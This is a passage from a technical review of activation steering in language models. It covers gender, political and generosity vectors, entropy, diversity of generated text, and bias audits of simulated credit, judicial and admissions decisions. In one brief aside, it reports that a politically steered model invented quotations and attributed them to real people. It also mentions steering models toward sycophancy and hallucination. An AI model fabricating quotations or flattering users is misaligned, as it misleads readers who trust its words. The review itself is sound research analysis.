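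The calibration has some weak points. Cyberey and colleagues warn that their validation prompts may not resemble the inputs in a real audit. They also reset every token, recomputing $\rho$ each time, although their extraction method reads activations only at the last token of a prompt. The neutral point for a last token may not be neutral for a comma in the middle of a sentence. Karvonen and Marks also edit every token, but they compute their averages over all token positions, which is better suited to editing every token.

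Calibrated coefficients still need to be converted to doses, and with these variants the size of the change depends on the input. For the activation (−1, 3, 2), removal makes a change equal to 27 percent of the activation's length, the midpoint edit 53 percent, and addition at α = 1 107 percent. Resetting also makes a 53 percent change even at α = 0, so with resetting, a coefficient of zero is not the same as no steering.

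### A comparison in Llama-2-7B

Simai and colleagues (October 2026) showed that a vector can change the gender of a model's next word without hiding the original gender. They took short biographies labeled by profession and gender, and added a fixed cue to each for Llama-2-7B to continue. They changed the last token's activation just before the output layer.

In one study, researchers measured success as the share of cases in which words for the target gender became more probable than words for the original gender. Plain addition of the vector achieved this in 92.6 percent of cases. They also trained a new probe to recover the original gender from the steered activations. It was 99.3 percent accurate, compared with 78.1 percent for a probe on the untouched activations.

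The two results are compatible because the output layer has fixed weights, while the new probe can learn from the steered activations. In the example, steering a male-marked prompt from −1 to 3 makes the output layer respond as it would to a female-marked prompt. But a probe trained on many steered activations with their original labels can learn where steering moved the originally male ones.

More surprisingly, steering made the original gender *easier* to recover. Adding the same vector to every activation would leave the differences between them unchanged, so the change must have depended on the original gender. Suppose a man's biography and a woman's biography both have a projection of 1, so they can't be told apart along this direction. Steering the man's towards "female" moves it to 5. The woman's either stays at 1 or, if steered towards "male", moves to −3, so the two can now be told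 apart.

A classifier trained before steering gives the opposite impression. In separate tests on BERT, DeepSeek and Llama 3.2, Simai and colleagues shifted the activations for women's biographies by the difference between the male and female averages. Classifiers trained on the original activations then labelled more than 99.5 percent of these biographies as male. This shows that steering works on a fixed classifier, but testing whether the gender information is still there requires training a new classifier on the steered activations.

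No layers remain between the edit and the logits, so adding a vector changes the logit difference between "she" and "he" by the same amount in every case. The success rate was 92.6 percent rather than 100 probably because, in some biographies, the original pronoun led by more than that amount. A larger coefficient should switch the pronoun in more of them, but it wouldn't hide the original gender. Steering in a middle layer could behave differently, because the later layers can respond to the change.

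The nonlinear alternative is an autoencoder, a pair of small networks that compress an activation and then rebuild it. Simai and colleagues trained the first network to produce a code of 512 numbers containing as little information about gender as possible. The second rebuilds the activation from this code and a gender label, so changing the label changes the gender encoded in the rebuilt activation. The method made the target gender's words more probable in 99.2 percent of cases and lowered the new probe's accuracy to 63.3 percent. Always guessing "male" would be only about 9 points less accurate, because about 54 percent of the biographies in the dataset are of men.

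The replacement also removed other information. It lowered the accuracy of a probe for profession from 56.2 to 49.5 percent, while plain addition left it unchanged. Repeating the replacement at every generated token raised perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, from 2.28 to 8.97. With addition, perplexity was 2.36.

A milder version keeps the original activation and adds only the difference between the autoencoder's outputs for the two gender labels. At a strength of 1.5, it converted 94.8 percent of cases with a perplexity of 2.65 and almost no loss of profession accuracy. It is only slightly better than addition at changing the gender of the next word, and its text is slightly less natural. Because it keeps the original activation, it probably keeps much of the original gender information.

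Plain addition therefore seems good enough for changing what the model writes but poor for concealing gender from another system. Anyone who knows the vector can also subtract it. Removal and midpoint editing would be more natural linear methods for concealment, because they give every activation the same projection onto the vector, which erases the original value. However, the Llama-2-7B comparison didn't include them, and a probe could still find gender in directions they leave unchanged.

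## Effects on generated text and its determinism

Steering changes text by changing which token the model picks at each step, and one changed pronoun can alter everything after it.

### From an activation to a word

The output layer has a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final activation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) starts from this relationship to model how steering raises the odds of a concept. Let $w$ be the row for "she" minus the row for "he". If a researcher adds a vector just before the output layer, and we ignore the rescaling that most models do there, the logit difference becomes

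$$w\cdot(h+\alpha v) = w\cdot h + \alpha\,(w\cdot v).$$

Suppose $w$ is (0.5, 0.1, 0) in the worked example. The male-marked activation (−1, 3, 2) then has a logit difference of −0.2, which gives "she" a probability of 45 percent if "she" and "he" are the only options. The partial gender vector (4, 0, 0) has a dot product of 2 with $w$, so adding it at α = 1 raises the logit difference to 1.8 and the probability of "she" to 86 percent.

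The same addition changes the logit of every other word according to that word's row, so job titles can change along with the pronouns. In *Steering small models using sparse auto-encoder features*, an undated student report on GPT-2 small, Wybitul and Gilligan computed a masculine-minus-feminine vector from 300 pairs of short stories. They compared it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many components, few of which are active at once. One feature similar to the vector promoted "himself", "Chairman", "Marshal" and "dictator". Features on the feminine side promoted "herself", "heroine", "Actress" and the names of female politicians. Some of this may come from the stories, which were deliberately stereotyped, such as a pair in which the man leads his nation to victory and the woman brokers peace.

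Wybitul and Gilligan then steered prompts that ended with "That's why her dad always called her his little". The unsteered model continued with "sister". When steered with three times the layer 8 vector, the model wrote "boy" for two prompts and "brother" for a third. The father calls "her" his little boy, which suggests that the vector changed the word without changing the character.

Their other measurements support the same conclusion. Masculine keywords appeared most often when they steered the last few layers, where they argue the vector acts almost directly on the logits. Adding the vector made the model worse at predicting feminine stories, as intended, but generally made it worse at predicting masculine stories too. GPT-2 small is a very weak model by current standards, so these results may be weak evidence of how deeply a gender vector can change a story in a modern model.

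Adding a vector at an earlier layer also changes the outputs of later layers, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* treats this change as a separate term in the final activation. The change in later layers is probably why steering can affect the tone or content of a text and not just its vocabulary.

### Hedging and register

The best example of a change in tone is the hedging in *It's How You Ask*, but the evidence is thin. Van Koevering and Field tried four nonzero coefficients in Llama 3.2 3B and described the results without counting hedges. Only α = 15 changed the tone, making the model hedge and produce fragments resembling tag questions. At α = −15, the model produced formatting errors, stray brackets and place names rather than the blunter, more confident text one would expect.

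The style of the prompts had a different effect from the vector. When Van Koevering and Field gave GPT-4 workplace requests in the style associated with women, its emails contained an average of 1.5 hedges, compared with 1.0 for the style associated with men. The women-associated style also led to job applications with slightly shorter words and a reading level about half a school grade lower. Signing the requests with a woman's or a man's name made no significant difference. The women-associated prompts were far more polite, but this difference did not carry over to the replies.

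The model writes plainer, less formal documents for people who ask in a certain style, which is a difference in how it treats users and not simply a copy of their style. The steering vector, by contrast, made the model write somewhat like those users. A vector computed from how a group writes does not necessarily reproduce how the model responds to that group, and the two effects could even be opposite.

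### Political leaning

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of the US Congress from tweets by Democratic members. The experiment used 150 prompts and steering strengths of 15 to 30 percent of the activation's length at layer 18. The model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of comprehensive insurance for every American when steered left, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. On a $15 minimum wage, the leftward completion cited an Economic Policy Institute study about gains for low-paid workers, and the rightward one cited a Cato Institute study about costs to families.

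Steering sometimes changed only the style and the sources. Both completions about repealing Obamacare opposed repeal, but the leftward one quoted a Democratic senator and the rightward one listed medical associations. Even at the lowest dose, the model also invented quotations and attributed them to real people, usually from the political camp it was steered toward. This is more serious than a change of opinion, because a reader may well recognise the speaker and believe the quotation.

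Steering also changed the answers to some prompts that don't mention politics. When asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and cheaper cities such as Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. According to Tam, steering did not affect the answers about which car to buy or the best energy source for a home.

Tam calls the changes systematic and predictable, but reports examples rather than rates. Of the five political prompts Tam prints, only those about Medicare and the minimum wage have completions that clearly reverse stance in the expected direction. The examples include completions steered left, steered right and generated with the direction removed, but no unsteered completion, so it is hard to tell how far each intervention moved the model from its default.

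The direction also came from a trained classifier. A difference-of-means vector from the same layer separated the parties' tweets much less well. It ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 72 percent of the time, compared with 94 or 95 percent for the classifier's direction. A plain difference of means might therefore steer political leaning less cleanly, although Tam did not test this.

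### What the model assumes about its user

The gender or age a model infers for its user can change its answers even if the user never states it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measured this with film recommendations in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 sets of matched conversations in which the user either gave hints, such as cultural references or hobbies, or made neutral remarks. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films. The study covered nine groups defined by race, gender or age, and five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

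Four to seven of the nine kinds of hint significantly changed the recommendations, depending on the model. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed them in all five models, while hints that the user was white changed them in none. The result for white users is a useful control because those conversations also differed in wording from the neutral ones.

Yan and colleagues then subtracted the activation on each neutral conversation from the activation on its matched conversation with hints. The longer this difference vector was, the more the recommendations tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. The correlation between the vector's length and the increase in gender-stereotyped films ranged from 0.69 for female hints in Qwen3-14B to −0.16 for male hints in Mistral 7B.

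Yan and colleagues also removed the average direction while the model generated its answer, to test whether the difference causes the change, since length alone doesn't show this. Removing the direction could suppress the effect of a hint, often better than a written instruction to ignore demographics did, and such instructions sometimes increased stereotyping. Removing one attribute's influence while leaving another's in place worked only for some models and attributes.

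Hints about two attributes combined almost additively inside the models but not in their recommendations. Together, two hints changed the recommended films 28 to 38 percent less than the sum of the changes from each hint alone. One reason may be that each list has only five films, and a film can be replaced only once. Adding two attribute vectors could likewise change a text less than their separate effects suggest.

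Users normally can't see these guesses. The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built for a Llama 2 chatbot displays them, and one version lets users change them, which steers the model. In the user study, the guesses became more accurate as the conversation went on, but much less so for women than for men, and the system often got women's gender and education wrong. The study was small, and the researchers planned to repeat it with a broader sample. If the pattern holds, women would have to correct more guesses, and until they did, they would get more answers based on wrong assumptions about them.

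### Three meanings of determinism

People who say that steering makes a model more deterministic can mean that the model produces the same text on every run (repeatability), that it puts most of the probability on one answer (concentration), or that the vector has a similar effect on different prompts (consistency).

Steering barely changes how repeatable the output is, because adding a fixed vector introduces no randomness. Under greedy decoding, small rounding differences between runs change the output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. A steering vector can therefore make the output slightly more or less repeatable by widening or narrowing the gap between those tokens.

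With random sampling, a fixed seed makes the program draw the same random numbers on every run. Suppose the program writes "she" when a number drawn between 0 and 1 is below the probability of "she". If steering raises that probability from 50 to 88 percent, the word changes only for draws between 0.50 and 0.88, or about 38 percent of seeds. Using the same seeds with and without steering therefore removes some random variation from the comparison. This benefit mostly ends at the first changed word, because the model then predicts later words from different preceding text in each run.

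Yan and colleagues used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain why the film lists differ, but the difference could still be small.

### How the coefficient changes concentration

Entropy measures concentration:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 1 bit for an even choice between two words and 0 when one word is certain. If the logit difference starts at $d_0$ and each unit of α adds $k$ to it, the probability of "she" is

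$$P(\text{she}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_0+k\alpha)}}.$$

The table uses $k = 2$, as in the worked example. It covers two cases: the model initially favors neither pronoun ($d_0 = 0$), or it initially favors "he" strongly ($d_0 = -4$).

| α | "She", from even odds | Entropy (bits) | "She", from a strong "he" default | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1.8% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.53 | 11.9% | 0.53 |
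| 2 | 98.2% | 0.13 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.025 | 88.1% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.13 |

When a model is equally likely to choose either of two options, each increase in steering strength makes its choice more deterministic. Lowering the temperature would not have this effect, because two equally likely options remain equally likely at any temperature.

Steering against a strong default first makes the model less deterministic. Entropy peaks at α = 2, where the push exactly cancels the default, and returns to its starting value at α = 4, where "she" is as probable as "he" was before steering. In general, steering against a default lowers entropy below its starting value only when α is greater than $2|d_0|/k$. Two researchers using the same vector could therefore reach opposite conclusions about determinism if one tests weak coefficients on sentences about surgeons and the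 other tests strong ones on sentences about "my friend".

Greedy decoding hides how much steering changes the probabilities. Suppose "she" has a probability of 47.5 percent and steering with α = 0.1 raises it to 52.5 percent. With sampling, about one sentence in twenty changes, but greedy decoding switches from always producing "he" to always producing "she". When the model starts with a strong "he" default, steering with α = 1 makes "she" more than six times as probable, yet the greedy output stays the same. Greedy results therefore show which prompts crossed the halfway point, and they can overstate the effect of a weak vector or miss the effect of a strong one.

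### Measured and predicted entropy

There seem to be no published measurements of entropy under gender steering, so the figures in the table are predictions from the formula. Existing gender results provide only indirect evidence. Simai and colleagues measured which gender's words were more probable after steering, but not by how much. Cyberey and colleagues moved many pronoun scores close to zero by removing the gender projection. This should have raised entropy in sentences where the model had strongly favored one pronoun, provided that the pronouns kept most of the probability.

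That condition matters because steering can move probability to words other than the two chosen ones, as it did with Llama in the mortgage experiment. Entropy between the two words can fall while the full distribution spreads out.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyzes a simplified model in which most tokens' probabilities rise, peak and then fall as the coefficient grows. Unrelated tokens peak earlier than tokens for the target concept, so there should be a useful range in which the concept dominates but many of its words can still appear. Past that range, the probability concentrates on a few tokens. As a female vector is strengthened, for example, "she", "mother" and "actress" might all become more common in the text before all but one or two of them disappear.

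Tests on language models with steering towards traits such as "evil" showed the same bumps. Unlike the simplified model, real transformers rescale the final activation, so as the coefficient grows without limit, the logits approach fixed values set by the vector's direction instead of growing forever. Entropy then levels off, though not necessarily at zero. The logits also stop depending on the prompt, which makes the model perfectly consistent across prompts, but by then its text is useless.

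### Consistency across prompts

At ordinary strengths, a vector that shifts the logits equally on every prompt can still change the probabilities by very different amounts. At α = 1 in the table's example, the logit difference rises by 2 for every prompt, but the probability of "she" rises by 38 percentage points from even odds, by 10 points from a strong "he" default and by less than 2 points from an equally strong "she" default. Reporting only probabilities can therefore make the vector seem to barely work on some prompts, when the difference comes from the defaults. Braun avoids this problem by comparing the answer's logits with and without the vector on each prompt.

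Some differences in how prompts respond to steering are real. The effect peaks at different coefficients in different contexts, so no single strength is best for every prompt. In Tam's experiment, the political direction changed answers to questions about the American Dream but apparently not to questions about cars. For some inputs, steering shifts the output in the wrong direction, which averages can hide.

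*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also provides some evidence that steering shifts models' political answers consistently across paraphrases. The study covered seven models, 14 languages and 11 ways of wording the prompts. However, it changed the outputs of selected attention heads rather than the residual stream, and paraphrases are an easier test than new topics.

### Diversity across many texts

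Steering can make a set of outputs less varied even as individual outputs become harder to predict on average. In a hypothetical set of prompts, half have a strong "he" default and half have an equally strong "she" default, with logit differences of −4 and 4. Each answer is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.13 bits, but the set is evenly split between the two pronouns. At α = 2, the first half gives either pronoun with equal probability and the second half almost always gives "she". The average entropy per prompt rises to about 0.50 bits, but the entropy of the pooled answers falls from 1 bit to 0.81 because three quarters of them are now "she".

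Two 2026 studies reached opposite conclusions about diversity. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, found that stronger steering reduced it. They steered two OLMo-2 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) towards unfaithfulness to a source, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. For each setting, the model wrote one answer to each of 100 prompts at a temperature of 1. They estimated diversity from how well the answers compressed together as a file, since repeated phrases compress well. In seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, diversity fell clearly as the steering coefficient rose, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where diversity rose with the coefficient (correlation 0.73). The variety of words within a single answer usually fell less.

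Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, found that steering usually increased the diversity of generated training examples. They used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to write the examples in 11 languages, many with little available text. One kind of vector pointed towards the target language, and the other pointed towards human-written text and away from machine-translated text. Diversity increased most in the smaller models and with steering at early layers. Gemma 2 27B was the main exception.

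These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the experiments differed in several ways.

| | Deshpande and colleagues | Cegin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Towards one kind of bad behaviour | Towards a language or human-written text |
| Layers steered | All | One at a time |
| Texts | One for each of 100 different prompts | 20 or 50 for each label |
| Diversity measure | Mainly compression and repeated phrases | Character sequences and differences in meaning |

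The effect of steering on diversity probably depends mostly on how varied the texts are without it. One hundred different prompts already produce varied answers, and steering them all towards sycophancy gives them something in common. A model that has to write 50 positive reviews in Maltese is more likely to repeat itself, so steering it away from the phrases it uses most can make the reviews more varied. The entropy table shows the same pattern, with entropy rising when steering moves the model away from a strong default and falling when the choice was open to begin with.

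Results from Cegin and colleagues offer some support for this. When the prompts included human-written examples, which already move the model away from its defaults, the gains were smaller and less consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language vector at layer 7 still raised the variety of character sequences by 43 percent, but a human-text vector at layer 15 lowered it by 18 percent.

Steering all the layers also makes a larger total change, which may have moved the OLMo models closer to the point where a few words dominate. Greater diversity isn't always an improvement, because errors and words from the wrong language also count as diversity. In Llama 3.1 70B, early steering with language vectors lowered an automated judge's ratings of fluency, correct language and correct label by about 10 percent. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

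Neither study steered a social attribute. For gender, the formula suggests that the same vector could make the output more varied or nearly uniform, depending on how strongly it is applied. If a model makes 98 of 100 fictional surgeons men, a moderate push towards "female" should give a more even mix, and a push twice as strong should make nearly all of them women.

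## Effects on simulated decisions about people

The effects of steering are easier to count in simulated decisions than in free text. Ma studied a dictator game in which the model decided as a male or female character, and steering probably had almost no effect. Cyberey and colleagues had the model judge people such as defendants and loan applicants. Steering clearly changed some of those decisions, but this doesn't show whether the model would discriminate in real use.

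### The dictator game

Each player in Ma's game starts with $20, and the dictator controls another $20. Giving away $10 leaves both players with $30, which counts as a fair split. Under the "take" wording, the dictator can also take up to $20 from the other player. After each decision, the model has to work out both players' final amounts, and Ma analysed only the trials in which it got them right.

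Of 1,000 trials without steering, 571 passed this check. The model gave half in 371 and nothing in 200. Ma used logistic regression to estimate how each variable changed the log odds of giving. The "give" wording nearly tripled the odds (coefficient 1.06), and expecting to meet the recipient more than doubled them (0.82). A female character increased giving by about 5 percentage points (0.21), but this effect was not significant (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.58).

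The steering experiment covered 61 values of the steering coefficient α, from −30 to 30, at each of 31 layers. Ma ran 1,000 new trials and repeated the regression for each of the 1,891 combinations. The regression coefficient for female was positive in 315 of the 320 significant combinations, even though many of them had a negative α. The correlation between α and the female coefficient was between −0.05 and 0.05.

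Ma expected a strong positive correlation and attributes its absence to complex interactions inside the model. Ma still concludes that many of the manipulations influenced the model's decisions, and suggests that researchers can pick a combination with the effect size they want.

### Why Ma injected only part of the gender vector

Adding the whole partial vector for gender might also have changed the model's style or the reasons it gave. To avoid this, Ma injected only the part that lies along the decision vector $v_D$, which points from giving nothing to giving half:

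$$p = \frac{\langle v_{G|\text{others}},\, v_D\rangle}{\lVert v_D\rVert^2}\,v_D$$

In the worked example, the partial gender vector was (4, 0, 0). If the decision vector is (1, 2, 2), their dot product is 4 and the squared length of the decision vector is 9, so the injected vector is 4/9 of the decision vector, or (0.44, 0.89, 0.89). It mostly changes the second and third numbers, which are zero in the partial gender vector, so it mainly pushes the model towards giving.

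The decision vector may not represent generosity very well either. Ma randomised the wording but not the decision, and the model gave more often under the "give" wording. The regression implies that about two thirds of the trials in which the model gave half used that wording, compared with about two fifths of those in which it gave nothing. The decision vector therefore contains some of the difference between the wordings, and its cosine similarity with the wording vector was close to 1.

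This probably explains why so little of the gender vector was left to inject. The partial vector has no wording component, so it must be nearly perpendicular to a decision vector that consists mostly of wording. The study's preprint, *Steering Prosocial AI Agents* (Ma, 2025), reports a dot product with the decision vector of at most about 0.01 in size for the partial gender vector, compared with up to about 10 for wording. Even at α = 30, the gender push would be only about 3 percent as large as the difference between the two wordings.

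### What a constant push can change

Ma's formula adds the same vector to every trial, whether the character is male or female. Suppose that the rest of the model is a linear read-out, meaning that each unit of α shifts the log odds of giving by a fixed amount $k$. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{give})}{1-P(\text{give})} = b_0 + b_F F + k\alpha,$$

where $F$ is 1 for a female character and 0 for a male one, and the other variables are held constant. Steering changes $k\alpha$ for everyone. The average gift moves, but the gap between the characters, $b_F$, stays the same.

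For example, if the log odds of giving are 0.5 for male characters and 0.7 for female ones, they give in 62 and 67 percent of trials. Steering that adds 1 to both log odds raises these shares to 82 and 85 percent. The average gift rises by almost $2, but the regression coefficient for "female" stays at 0.2.

Ma derives a similar approximation, in which the steered decision is the original decision plus α times a sensitivity term. If that sensitivity is the same for male and female characters, steering should not change the gap between them. To widen the gap, one could add the vector for female characters and subtract it for male ones, or scale each activation's own gender projection. Adding the same vector for all characters could also change the gap if later layers responded nonlinearly, but that would probably produce some pattern across coefficients or layers, and Ma found no clear pattern.

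An unchanged gender gap can also explain the 320 significant results. If the true coefficient was 0.18 in every run, slightly below the baseline estimate, and the standard error was about 0.18, then 17 percent of the 1,891 runs would be significant and only about three would be significantly negative. Ma found that 17 percent were significant and five were significantly negative. If there were no gender difference, about 95 runs would be significant by chance, and about half of those would be negative.

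I chose 0.18 to match the 17 percent, so their agreement alone proves little. The small number of negative results is better evidence, because random disturbances around zero would have produced many more. In the one example the preprint gives in full, the coefficient was 0.16 at layer 1 with α = 30.

Most likely, the model gives slightly more often when playing a woman, and steering did not change this difference. One run is too small to detect such a difference reliably. An 80 percent chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.18 would require about 4,800 usable trials. Choosing the combination with the desired effect size would mostly mean choosing a run that reached it by chance.

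### An unusual baseline

The number of trials that passed the logic check also suggests that steering did very little. Across the 1,891 combinations, the number that passed had a standard deviation of 15.3. If every combination had the average pass rate of 61.5 percent, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 15.4.

The average number of passes was 615, compared with 571 in the baseline. Ma suggests that the injection nudges the model towards a clearer decision and so helps it follow the format and get the arithmetic right. But it is hard to see why injections in opposite directions would help equally. The baseline may simply have been an unusual run.

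The preprint's appendix also shows that the coefficient for expecting to meet the recipient was at least as high in the baseline as in nearly every other run. Ma interprets the lower values under steering as an interaction between gender and social distance, but an unusually high baseline would produce them too. The baseline and steered trials used separate scripts, so a small difference in the code could explain the difference in results. The simplest check would be to look at the 31 combinations with α = 0, because they involve no steering.

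### Keeping only the trials that passed

Analysing only the trials that passed the check can create a gender gap where none exists. Suppose that, for each gender, the model gives half in 300 of 500 trials and nothing in the other 200. Of the 300, 180 pass the check for each gender, but of the 200, 100 pass for male characters and only 80 for female ones. Among the trials that pass, the model gives half in 64% for male characters (180 of 280) and 69% for female ones (180 of 260), although the rate across all trials is 60% for both.

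Among the trials that pass, male characters give in 64 percent and female characters in 69 percent. The difference in log odds is 0.22, about the same as in Ma's baseline, even though the two groups were equally generous.

In Ma's baseline, 302 passes had male characters and 269 had female ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the 334 passes with the "give" wording and the 237 with "take" is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the wording affected which trials entered the analysis.

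*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that comparing groups selected on something the treatment can affect has no causal interpretation in general. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) finds a related problem in simulated survey experiments, where keeping only respondents who passed three imperfect attention checks substantially biased the estimates. Those checks came before the treatment, whereas Ma's check comes after the decision, so the decision itself can affect who passes.

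Selection could explain a stable gap between male and female characters, but it could explain a change in the gap under steering only if steering changed which trials pass. The simplest remedy is to analyse the decisions in all 1,000 trials and report the result for the selected trials separately.

### Vectors that do change the average gift

Other experiments show that steering can increase giving in the dictator game when the vector comes from a direct contrast in generosity. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) subtracted Qwen 2.5-7B's average activations on selfish answers from those on altruistic answers. Without steering, the model gave an average of $15 out of $100. With the vector added at layer 20 and α = 3, it gave as much as $55.

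Steering in the opposite direction worked less well. Negative coefficients down to −2 made the model slightly more selfish, but more negative ones increased its offers, so a linear read-out is only a rough approximation when steering is strong. The model's words and choices also changed by different amounts. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, raising α from 0 to 5 tripled an automated judge's altruism ratings, but the amount offered rose by only 50%.

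Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used the same Llama model as Ma. They compared prompts that differed in one word, which made the character generous or selfish, and built a steering vector from the sparse autoencoder features that differed between these prompts. When they added the vector to a prompt with no assigned character, the model gave steadily more as α increased. Negative coefficients moved it towards giving nothing, and positive ones towards an equal split.

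The same vector worked in a trust game, where the model decides how much of its money to invest with another player. The model invested 16 percent without steering, 43 percent at α = 1 and 3 percent at α = −1. The vector barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it didn't just make the model write larger numbers. Zhang and colleagues didn't steer gender, but their results make it unlikely that Ma's steering failed because this model's gifts are hard to change.

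### Measuring sensitivity by steering

Cyberey and colleagues tested decisions *about* people, using gender and race vectors in four simulated tasks.

| Task | Information given to the model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial | Something the defendant said, in African American Language or the English most white Americans speak | Conviction or acquittal; death or life sentence |
| Credit | One of 1,000 financial profiles from a German dataset | Probability of "bad" credit |
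| Admissions | Grades, activities, recommendation letters and first name | Probability of acceptance |
| Medical | An exam question about a patient | Probability of the correct answer |

They first ran ordinary input tests, which change the gender or race in the prompt and compare the average outcomes. For the steering test, they neutralised or removed any explicit mention of the attribute and reset each activation to its neutral point. They then steered with 11 coefficients from −1 to 1 and fitted a straight line to the outcomes:

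$$y' = a + \bar S\,\alpha$$

The slope $\bar S$ is the model's sensitivity. A positive slope means that steering towards "female" (for gender) or "Black" (for race) raises the outcome. If the predicted rate of bad credit is 45 percent at α = −1, 40 percent at 0 and 35 percent at 1, the slope is −5.

This is the change for one unit of α, and the difference between the male and female ends is twice as large, at 10 percentage points. Cyberey and colleagues compare this one-unit change with the full difference between women and men in the input test, so their comparison understates how much steering changes the outcome.

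A slope can also miss real effects. For example, if the rate is 40 percent without steering and 45 percent with equally strong steering in either direction, the slope is zero. Averaging over applicants can hide effects that go in opposite directions for different applicants. The full curves and the spread across applicants would therefore be useful alongside the slope.

For attributes that should be irrelevant, the audit requires a slope within a chosen tolerance of zero. It can also test attributes that *should* matter, such as grades in university admissions.

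### Where steering found more bias

In the credit task, the effects of stating the applicant's gender and steering the model differed most in Llama-3.1-8B. Stating that the applicant was female instead of male lowered the predicted rate of bad credit by only 0.69 percentage points. The steering slope was −5.11, so the model judged applicants considerably more favourably when steered towards "female".

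Saul-7B, the legal model, had an even larger contrast in the judicial task. Changing the dialect from mainstream English to African American Language raised the conviction rate by 2.91 points, while the slope for the race vector was 19.66. If the effect were linear, steering across the whole range would change the conviction rate by about 39 points.

That last figure depends heavily on the vector. The race vector from the identity texts gave Saul-7B a slope of only 4.62. Cyberey and colleagues say this is probably because the two vectors differ in layer and scale. Both slopes are in the direction of more convictions, but the earlier figure is not a stable estimate of how biased the model is.

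With steering, most models showed differences below 1 point on the admissions and medical tasks, which Cyberey and colleagues take as evidence that their method doesn't systematically exaggerate bias. In one case, the input test showed a larger difference than steering did. Qwen2.5-7B accepted Black applicants 3.18 points more often than white ones when their race was stated alongside their names, but the slopes for the two race vectors were only 0.88 and 0.14.

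The audit also didn't include random or placebo vectors, so we don't know what slopes steering with an unrelated vector would produce. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), steering along a direction for age changed the rate of stereotyped answers much more than steering along random directions of equal length. The effect of a direction for religion was indistinguishable from that of random ones, so without the comparison the researchers would have reported a religion effect that wasn't there.

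### Where the signs disagree

The conviction results are the hardest to interpret because the input tests and steering often show effects in opposite directions. Numbers in this table are in percentage points, and a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants. The steering columns give slopes.

| Model | Dialect changed in prompt | Race stated in prompt | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
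|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Stating that a defendant was Black lowered convictions in all four models, while steering towards "Black" raised them. Cyberey and colleagues stress that the two steering vectors agree with each other, while the two input tests often disagree. They suggest the input tests conflict because the models often associate a sentence with a racial group other than the one it is labelled with.

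This may explain why dialect and stated race have different effects, but it doesn't explain why the effects of steering contradict those of stated race, which is the clearest racial information a prompt can contain. Perhaps training against overt racism makes the models lenient when race is mentioned, and steering bypasses that response. Or perhaps both race vectors partly represent a shared stereotype.

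Input tests and steering also gave effects with opposite signs in other tasks. Fin-Llama3, a financial model, predicted bad credit 1.10 points more often for applicants described as women, but its steering slope was −3.66. On admissions, Ministral-8B favoured Black applicants slightly in the input tests and white applicants under steering.

### Evidence from names

Cyberey and colleagues tested whether steering reveals a risk that real inputs could trigger. They replaced the stated gender in the credit profiles with first names, grouped by the share of babies with each name who were girls in the birth records. If the model is sensitive to gender, more strongly gendered names should produce a larger gap.

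The table compares the results. Negative numbers mean that the model predicted bad credit less often for women, or when steered towards "female".

| Model | Stated gender | Steering slope | Only the most gendered names | Names at least about 90% one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −1.17 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
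| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

The paper gives two different values for stated gender in Qwen, but neither changes the overall pattern.

The results with names are evidence for the audit. In all four models, names produced a gap in the direction that steering predicted, including in Fin-Llama3, where the test with stated gender had pointed the other way. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most gendered names also produced a gap almost as large as the slope, which an auditor who relied only on stated gender would have missed.

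However, the gap in Llama falls from 4.26 to 1.26 points when the test includes slightly less gendered names as well as the most gendered ones, so the added names probably have very little effect of their own. If gender were the main cause, a name given to girls 95 percent of the time should have nearly the same effect as one given only to girls.

The most gendered names may differ from the others in more than gender. Common names usually have at least a few registrations for the other sex, so names without any are probably rarer, and they could also suggest a different age or ethnicity. Comparing names matched on rarity and on the age and ethnicity they suggest would show how much of the 4.26 points is due to gender.

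### Does sensitivity mean discrimination?

Cyberey and colleagues argue that input tests can't cover every word that suggests gender, and that developers can train a model to pass the tests they expect. Steering avoids both problems by changing the model's internal representation directly. The main objection is that a model can be very sensitive to internal changes that real inputs never produce.

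The size of a gap in real use depends on the sensitivity and on how far apart real applications are along the vector. For a linear response,

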